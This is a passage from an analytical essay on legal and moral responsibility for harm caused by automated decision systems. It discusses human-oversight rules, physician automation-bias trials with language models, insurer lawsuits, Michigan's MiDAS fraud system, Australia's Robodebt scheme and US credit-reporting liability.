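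Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case in the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed between stations without the crew realising, and the notice showing which station had control was in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

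The scholars chose these accidents because the operator took the blame, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, but we can see from them how it happens. Investigators can easily find the last person who touched the controls. It is harder to trace the decision to leave out a gauge, which a committee may have made years earlier.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial American risk-assessment tools. Green found fault with all three approaches the policies took.

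- Some restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone. An agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the output.
- Some require that a person keep the final discretion. But people often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges had the opposite problem and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.
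- Some demand "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defined it. The usual ingredients are the power to override, an explanation of the output and an instruction to consider all the evidence. Green found little evidence that these improve decisions, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Green's second criticism is that the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system and, afterwards, for its leaders and the vendor to escape blame. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a caseworker had to review.

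Courts have accepted similar assurances. In State of Wisconsin v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot affect the sentence, and that if it can, the court's worries about errors and bias remain, and judges may not notice how much the score has influenced them.

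Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that their reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would move responsibility from the reviewer to the deployer and the authorising institution. The proposal seems right for errors that no reviewer could detect, but it is less clear that it should relieve the reviewer of responsibility for errors she could easily have detected, such as the duplicate wage.

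### Experiments with doctors

Much of Green's evidence is about older tools, and many of the experiments used laypeople. Later studies, mainly in medicine, have tested how well professionals resist wrong advice from newer systems.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT. The physicians given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

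Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy by randomly assigning 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Everyone could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and its advice on three contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and shown a rating for each piece of advice, colour-coded like a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other.

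The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit may be small. The physicians in this group received both cues, so it is unclear which one helped. The ratings also came from three other language models and would help little with an error that all the models share. Still, the trial suggests that a deployer can improve a reviewer's work by changing what she sees on screen.

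The most detailed results come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches medical literature and answers questions with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

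Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A hospital could reasonably cite these figures as a reason to use CORA, but they do not measure how well physicians check its mistakes. The 48 cases in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong are a better test of that. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%.

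Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting citations, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Many physicians read a source, thought it supported the answer and gave way. A careful reviewer should do roughly that when the evidence appears to be against her, so it would be hard to call them negligent.

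*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance seldom did harm. Across 5,264 AI-assisted observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 cases (0.6%), and the study attributed the harm to adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 (0.2%). The overall harm was low largely because the AI was seldom wrong. It was wrong in only 120 cases, so the 12 are a tenth of the cases in which it could have misled a pathologist.

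A deployer needs to know whether people decide better with the system than without it, and in these studies they often did. But a court considering a reviewer's fault needs to know whether a reasonable person in her position would have caught this particular error. If a third of specialists abandon a correct answer under test conditions, a specialist who does the same at work has not obviously fallen below the standard of the profession. The deployer can read the same studies, so it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

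### What can the reviewer change?

A reviewer's influence also depends on where the designers put her in the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this mathematically using "oracle machines", a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the reply.

In this case the outside source is a human. If *T* is the program and *f* is the human's way of answering questions, *Tᶠ* is the combined system. The same person can have a great deal of influence or none, depending on how someone has designed *T*. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the program altogether does not count. This gives three types of set-up:

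- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries. The person can only let it finish or stop it, like a driver who can accept or reject the single route that a navigation program suggests. Mathematically, the program computes a function that does not depend on the human.
- In endpoint action, the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. Here the driver chooses among several routes. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
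- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit. The driver and the program work out the destination, the departure time and the stops together. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

In Chiodo and colleagues' categories, an official who can only accept or reject a recommendation to stop someone's benefit is doing trivial monitoring. The name is unfortunate, because the woman only needed someone to reject the recommendation. An official with a reject button, ten minutes and a set of payslips would have protected her better than one who had to answer twenty questions in two minutes. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that the power to stop a system is crucial for safety and that frequent interaction can be superficial, but their categories measure how much influence a reviewer has on the output, not how well the reviewer can use it.

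They also sort failures into five groups: the machine's components, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. They based the groups on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they compared with earlier literature. The groups are a checklist and do not show how common each failure is.

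The checklist identifies failures in every group when applied to the Uber crash in Tempe. The safety driver could brake or steer but could not otherwise affect the car's decisions, so this was also trivial monitoring. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the driver had nothing to do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is about as long as a human takes to react. The driver had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

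No one could have used that warning. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, so one can blame both the driver and the design. Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal and civil liability both fell on the driver, which overstates the driver's civil liability, given Uber's settlement.

The paper claims that more interaction between a person and a program makes a decision easier to explain but makes responsibility for it harder to attribute. When the program asks questions along the way, each question reveals something about what it is doing. But when a person has answered fifty questions and the program has adjusted to each answer, it is hard to tell which answer led to the harm. With a single approval at the end, everyone knows who approved, but nobody can see how the program reached its recommendation.

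Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they support it only with an informal argument about how people and programs become entangled. Their mathematics defines the three set-ups and does not prove the trade-off. Some processes with many questions will be easy to untangle, for example if each answer settles a separate item on a form. A single approval is clear but can mislead, because it identifies the person who clicked without showing that she was at fault. For the same reason, Chiodo and colleagues warn against treating her as a scapegoat.

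### Reviewers who may not have decided anything

In two American lawsuits against health insurers, the plaintiffs allege that reviewers had almost no say. The plaintiffs in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, are challenging nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment for elderly patients against the advice of their doctors. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from that target. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

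If the allegation about the targets is true, the staff had the authority to disagree with the program but risked their jobs if they did. It would be unfair to hold such an employee responsible for a wrong estimate, and much easier to justify holding the managers who set the targets responsible.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them. Claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived in part. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff or physicians would make the coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether they had. The judge was deciding only which claims could go forward, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling contained no finding about how UnitedHealth made its decisions.

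Members sued the insurer Cigna in California in July 2023 over how quickly it reviewed claims with PxDx, a program that checks whether a treatment matches the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Relying on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, they allege that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit and let others proceed, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

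Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If the allegation is correct, Cigna designed a process that needed only signatures from its doctors. But a doctor who signs a medical judgment without reading the file presumably knows it, whereas the system may have misled the physicians who trusted CORA's citations. The Cigna doctors would bear some fault for signing, even if Cigna bore more.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method but would not disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

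Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the woman who challenged her credit score would have had no one to hold to account, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have said that it had not decided anything.

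Chiodo and colleagues treat this as a case where an endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring. They suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided violating Article 22 by involving the human more closely. The Court did not find a violation, because it left the German court to decide whether an exception in national law applied. Even so, the judgment means that a company that produces a score cannot always defend itself by pointing to a human later in the chain who made the final decision. The same reasoning might apply to the benefits agency if its officials nearly always follow the score, though the agency itself would then be running the automated process. The judgment concerns rights under data protection law and does not settle who pays for the unpaid rent.

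### When can a reviewer fairly bear fault?

Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person may legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the Learned Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. The problem for Htin is that nobody has defined the burden of checking an AI system's output. If a hospital uses a tool because it finds tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify the result by eye. Htin concludes that the burden is effectively infinite. That is too strong, because although looking harder at the image would not help, the doctor could order a biopsy, which has a known cost.

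The burden of checking also depends on who bears it. Under the formula, the benefits agency should pay for its officials to open the payslips. If this check takes ten minutes per file, an official can deal with 42 files in a seven-hour day instead of 200, and the other 158 will pile up. Only the agency can hire more people to deal with them.

Htin would therefore treat a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. For instance, a court might have judges write down their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score. Deployers would also have to train people for the system's failures, not just its normal operation. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. Judges need not adopt these proposals for how negligence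 law should develop.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains the kind of definition that Green could not find in earlier policies. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the deployer has designated, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the main factors behind it. The deployer need not reveal source code or other trade secrets to her.

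The definition describes good review and does not assign fault for bad review, but it is a useful starting point. Together with the evidence from the experiments and the allegations against the insurers, it suggests five tests:

- Authority: could she change or refuse the outcome? The benefits official could. A clerk who only forwards the system's decision could not.
- Time: could she examine the evidence in the time she had? Two minutes is too little for a ten-minute check.
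- Information: did she have the underlying evidence as well as the score, and was the error visible in it? The duplicate wage was, but a bad proxy would not have been.
- Training: had anyone taught her how the system goes wrong? General training may not be enough, as the trial with 44 physicians suggests.
- Incentives: could she disagree with the system without suffering for it? Staff with a 1% target, if the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, could not.

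Colorado's definition covers authority, information and training. It does not mention time or incentives, though a reviewer with two minutes could hardly consider primary evidence. An agency could designate well-trained officials, give them every document and still promote the ones who approve the most recommendations. A court should ask separately about such incentives.

When a reviewer fails one of these tests, the fault belongs mainly to whoever set the conditions, usually the deployer. Even if she passes all five, a court can divide the fault, as the jury did between the driver and the manufacturer in Benavides v. Tesla. The benefits official had the authority to refuse and could have opened the payslips, but her workload left her too little time, so most of the fault for the missed duplicate is the agency's. If she had been given only thirty files that day and had approved the stop without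 looking, much more of the fault would be hers.

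## Who answers when a public authority deploys the system?

Unlike the members suing UnitedHealth, who could rely on their contracts with the insurer, the woman with the unpaid rent has no contract with the benefits agency. Claims against public authorities also follow different rules.

A company may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a public authority may take someone's money only if a law gives it the power. If the agency lacked that power, a court could cancel its decision on judicial review. That would restore the woman's benefit, but it would not compensate her if she had been evicted in the meantime.

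Immunities also rule out many claims for damages. In the United States, people who say that state officials violated their constitutional rights usually sue under a federal statute, Section 1983, but they cannot use it to claim damages from a state. Individual officials have qualified immunity, which defeats the claim unless the official violated a right that was already clearly established. Judges and legislators have absolute immunity for their judicial and legislative acts, so nobody can collect damages from a magistrate for issuing a warrant or from a senator for voting for an excessive penalty.

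Two benefits systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, show what is left. Both followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so neither was AI in the current sense, but they involved the same kinds of people as an AI system does.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Judge Alice Batchelder describes how it worked in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. An investigation usually began either when a former employer objected to a claim and the agency accepted the objection without question, or when MiDAS spread a person's wages for the quarter evenly over 13 weeks and compared them with her benefits.

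Batchelder gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS divides the $1,300 by the quarter's 13 weeks and treats her as having earned $100 in each, including the weeks when she was out of work, which makes her January benefits look improper.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers, such as "I needed the money", but none that said she met the conditions. Three of the eight produced an automatic finding of fraud, even if she had denied giving false information. Four produced a finding of overpayment by mistake, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. MiDAS also issued a finding of fraud if she did not reply within ten days. Federal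 investigators later concluded that most of the automatic fraud findings came about this way.

People had many innocent reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of records, so it sent notices to people who had stopped claiming benefits long before, often at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer opened. The post office returned thousands of letters. Anyone who learned of a finding could phone for an explanation, but state auditors found that over 90% of calls to the number went unanswered.

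The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, with interest of 1% a month. For $400 of benefits and four years of interest, Batchelder calculates a bill of $3,232, made up of the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest.

### What the state found when it checked

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings (70%) were wrong or unsupported.

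Crootof and colleagues cite a 93% error rate for the computer alone. That figure comes from an earlier, partial check reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and Batchelder notes that people have since questioned it. The completed review is the better source, though the state was checking its own work.

A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. According to the state, most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could detect a mismatch between wages and benefits, but a multiple-choice form is a poor way to tell a lie from a misunderstanding. Even the two appeal judges who ruled for the officials in Cahoo wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about intent.

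The investigators' high error rate can be explained by the use of averaged wages as evidence, without automation bias. When the state had re-examined about half of the cases with staff involvement, it found that averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice. An investigator whose office accepts averaged wages as evidence will confirm a finding based on them however carefully she reads the file.

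### Bauserman: suing the agency

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits. It returned his money.

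In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Bauserman claimed that the agency had violated his right to due process under the state constitution by taking his property without proper notice or a chance to respond. The agency argued that he could not claim damages for this, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it by four votes to three. The court held that people can claim damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It also held that the state answers for its agents whether or not they were following official policy. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a right to damages.

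The court, like the judge in the UnitedHealth case, was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, so it did not decide who had caused the harm. Bauserman also did not need to separate the contractor's part from the manager's, because the agency had taken his money and the state answered for the agency.

The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people would share the money, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost.

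Many more people had been accused. But according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Others could turn to the state's own review, which refunded more than $20.8 million.

### Cahoo: suing the vendors and officials

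Patti Cahoo learned that she supposedly owed $34,475 when she checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy. In 2017 she and others sued three contractors and nineteen agency staff members in federal court under Section 1983. That statute makes each defendant liable only for their own conduct, so the court had to examine what each had done.

By 2021, two contractors and five officials remained as defendants. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered whether a jury could find each of them responsible.

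- CSG Government Solutions managed the project. The state had relied on its expertise to write the specification, which required the system to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging wages in some cases. It later advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer, and the agency ignored the advice.
- FAST Enterprises configured the software and produced the templates for the letters. It said that the agency was the true culprit and that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith.
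- Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, when much of MiDAS was already running. She had the final say over forms and changes to the system.
- Stephen Geskey, a lawyer, headed the policy unit. He testified that he had recommended against the automatic rules for finding fraud.
- Three managers worked on collecting debts or on bankruptcy cases. They had not approved the forms or policies in dispute, and the judge dismissed the claims against them.

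The judge applied the but-for test to the contractors and then asked whether the harm had been foreseeable. Without CSG's research and advice, he wrote, the agency could not have developed MiDAS. The agency made the final decisions, but a contractor can still be a legal cause if it could foresee that the agency would act on its work. He compared CSG to a probation department that recommends a religious treatment programme to a sentencing judge. The department can be liable because the sentencing judge would naturally follow its recommendation.

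FAST had a stronger argument, since it may have had little control over the agency's policies. But it had agreed that its templates would comply with state and federal law when delivered. Michigan law also already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and the judge observed that a computer system was clearly not a representative. The judge decided only that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider whether the contractors had caused the harm.

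He also sent the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey to a jury, but in 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave both of them qualified immunity. By then the judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, and only four plaintiffs remained. All four had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings, and the state had sent notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that such notices and procedures were inadequate.

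The majority therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated anyone's rights or were responsible for the forms. It accepted that the unanswered phones might reflect badly on the agency, but nobody had offered evidence connecting the problem to these two officials. Batchelder would have let a jury decide. She pointed out that many letters never reached anyone, so a right of appeal that expired after 30 days was of little use.

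The four plaintiffs received nothing from the officials, and their claims against the two contractors were still pending when the appeal court ruled. Yet their case produced a much better account of what went wrong than Bauserman, where the people who were paid did not have to prove any of it. The account includes which consultant had recommended averaging and which lawyer said he had objected.

### Robodebt: correct arithmetic, unlawful rule

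Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. To make the two comparable, it divided the annual figure by the 26 fortnights in a year.

Suppose a man is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. He then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, A$26,000 in total. Averaged over the whole year, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight he was unemployed. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the system would reduce each past payment by A$400 and demand A$5,200 that he does not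 owe.

Australian social security law based most of these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. An annual average cannot show that, so a debt that rested on the average alone had no legal basis. A programmer who tested the calculation would still have found that it worked, because there was no mistake in the division or the tax record.

Officials had used averaging for many years before Robodebt, but they had investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. The new scheme left recipients to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not provide fortnightly figures, the system used the average. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* describes the process as having little or no human oversight. An official with the payslips could have caught the error in the example without knowing about the legal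 problem. By removing that check, the government exposed far more people to a rule that was already unlawful.

A Royal Commission into the scheme, an independent public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found in its July 2023 report that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that the method might not comply with the legislation. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 left this warning out. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, had reached the same conclusion.

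The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

That commission at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of people complained, and that the commission's inspector found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that the investigation that followed found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. According to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally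 misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet submission. In 2017, Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

Morrison was one of the four people the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared of corruption. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he writes that it also cleared him of misleading the cabinet. So two official inquiries with access to the documents came to different conclusions about him. A finding about corruption also does not settle whether he did his job, because a minister can fail to check whether a scheme is lawful without being corrupt.

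### What Robodebt's victims received

The Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, stop pursuing certain invalid debts and accept declarations that some of its decisions had not been validly made, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. People also got back the money they had repaid. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the A$112 million as similar to the interest they could have earned on that money.

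Interest does not compensate people for lost sleep or the loss of a home. The settlement focused on unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money that the defendant had no right to keep. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* notes that the court called the negligence claims "something of a distraction".

The Royal Commission's evidence gave the claimants' lawyers material to support a claim of misfeasance in public office, and they appealed against the settlement in September 2024. Such a claim requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was; carelessness is not enough. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia set aside the old settlement and approved a new one. Its summary of the issues refers to "ministerial incompetence" and to the failure of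 ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful.

The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier sum, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants. According to a Federal Court of Australia (2025) document, the claimants' side proposed setting aside A$403.55 million of the compensation for their claims, an average of about A$3,200 per claimant.

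Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

No court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, because the parties settled it. An expert quoted in SBS News' *$548.5 million* called the result "accountability avoided". The settlement guarantees claimants payment and spares them a trial in which they would have had to prove what officials knew, but it leaves the public without a judgment on whether any minister or official deliberately broke the law.

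### Reaching the institution that said yes

Courts in both countries could deal with the agency's decisions more easily than with the approval behind them. They could declare debts invalid, order refunds and, in Michigan, allow a claim for damages. They could also hold an agency to its promises. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended a separate federal lawsuit in 2017 with an agreement that codified the changes it had made since switching off automatic fraud findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

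Part of the harm in Michigan came from the legislature, which had written the 400% penalty into law. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency could not lower it alone. A court can strike down an unconstitutional penalty, but it cannot choose a more sensible one or order the legislators who voted for the penalty to compensate anyone. Only voters and other legislators can hold them accountable for that vote.

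An inquiry can trace a failure further back than a lawsuit can because it does not need a claimant who can name the right defendant. The Royal Commission could follow the proposal from the department to the cabinet and ask at each stage what had happened to the legal advice. It could not order compensation or punish anyone, but its evidence helped the claimants obtain far more money.

An inquiry may learn what an official did from compelled evidence that a prosecutor cannot use. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence, as Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* reports. Key statements and admissions from the investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

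An ombudsman is cheaper and quicker for someone with a small debt, but usually makes recommendations rather than binding orders, and depends on honest answers. Robodebt continued for about two years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman, though nobody can know whether a truthful answer would have stopped it sooner.

Outside supervisors can also put pressure on an agency. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff saw no such limit in the rules, but the department formally found violations of federal law that November. The state moved her out of her post and into special projects in January 2017, according to another Associated Press (2017) report.

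Legislatures control the money and the law that compensation depends on. Michigan's legislature set aside the $20 million for the settlement a month before the state announced it, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The Australian government has promised legislation to exempt the new Robodebt payments from tax and benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without the exemptions, the government could take back part of the compensation through tax or reduced benefits.

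The party responsible for a scheme may also control parliament, which is a weakness of relying on parliament to hold it to account. A new government set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt in 2022, nearly three years after the scheme had ended. The previous government, which had run the scheme, had not set one up.

### Does sharing the blame let the authority off?

One serious argument against tracing a public decision back through contractors and officials is that the law gives the decision to the authority, which has a duty to make it properly. If the authority can share the blame with a software company, it has less reason to check what it buys, and a claimant may face several defendants who each have a partial excuse. This is roughly what happened in Cahoo. FAST blamed the agency, the director had inherited a nearly complete system, the policy lawyer said the director or her predecessor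 had ignored his advice, and the collections managers had no power over fraud findings.

The argument is persuasive about who should pay the victim. An authority that uses public power to take someone's money should have to return it and pay for the damage, whichever contractor wrote the letter. Bauserman came close to this rule, because the state had to answer for its agents and the claimants did not have to work out each agent's role.

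The case for holding the authority liable is less persuasive as a reason to exempt everyone else. A contractor's liability can be added to the authority's without reducing what the authority owes the victim. The federal judge in Cahoo made a similar point about causation, that a defendant does not escape liability merely because others also contributed to the harm. If only the authority pays, the money comes from taxpayers, including the people the authority wrongly accused, and a consultant who recommended an unlawful method can sell the same advice to another state.

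The woman in the benefit case should therefore be able to claim the whole loss from the agency without proving whether the minister, the official or the software company was most at fault. The agency and any inquiry can investigate fault afterwards, with documents and powers she does not have. But she can claim only if the law allows damages against the agency, and in Michigan that depended on a single vote.

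## When can a claim reach the developer or the data supplier?

If the law bars the woman from claiming damages from the benefits agency, she could try the payroll-data firm that listed her wage twice or the software company that built the model that scored her. She has no contract with either company, and neither stopped her payments, so she needs a law under which a company owes a duty to a person it has never dealt with. The United States has had such a law for one kind of data since 1970.

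### Separate duties for supplier, compiler and user

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers reports about people's finances, character or personal characteristics that others use to decide on credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. The companies that compile and sell these reports, such as Equifax and TransUnion, are "consumer reporting agencies". Banks, employers and others who supply the information are "furnishers", and Congress gave them duties of their own in 1996.

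If the benefit case had happened in the United States, the woman's employer would probably be the furnisher and the benefits agency would be the user. The payroll-data firm could well count as a reporting agency, as Equifax's wage-verification service does.

| Party | Main duties | When the affected person can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Furnisher | Not to report information it knows is wrong, and to investigate when a reporting agency passes on a dispute | Only if she disputed the information through the reporting agency and the furnisher did not investigate properly |
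| Reporting agency | To follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and to reinvestigate disputed information | If it breaches either duty |
| User | To have a permitted purpose, and to tell her when a report counts against her. An employer must show her the report before it rejects her | Over a missing advance copy from an employer, but in most courts not over a missing notice afterwards |

A claimant does not have to work out in advance whose records are wrong. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt even though her card issuer had credited the fees back. She sued three reporting agencies for failing to reinvestigate properly and also named the card issuer as a defendant. The court refused to dismiss her claims against the agencies.

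A person who proves a wilful violation can claim between $100 and $1,000 without showing that it harmed her. Mondaq's *California Courts Of Appeal Split On Standing Requirement* reports that a California appeal court confirmed this in June 2026, though another had ruled the opposite way in 2022 and federal courts still require a concrete harm. Such sums matter mainly when many people sue together. TransUnion faces a class of roughly 800,000 people who accuse it of selling reports to a sham debt collector, according to Varona (2026), in *TransUnion Can't Break Up Class In Credit Report Privacy Suit*. At $100 each, they would receive $80 million. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that Equifax agreed to pay $100 million over a coding error that sent lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022.

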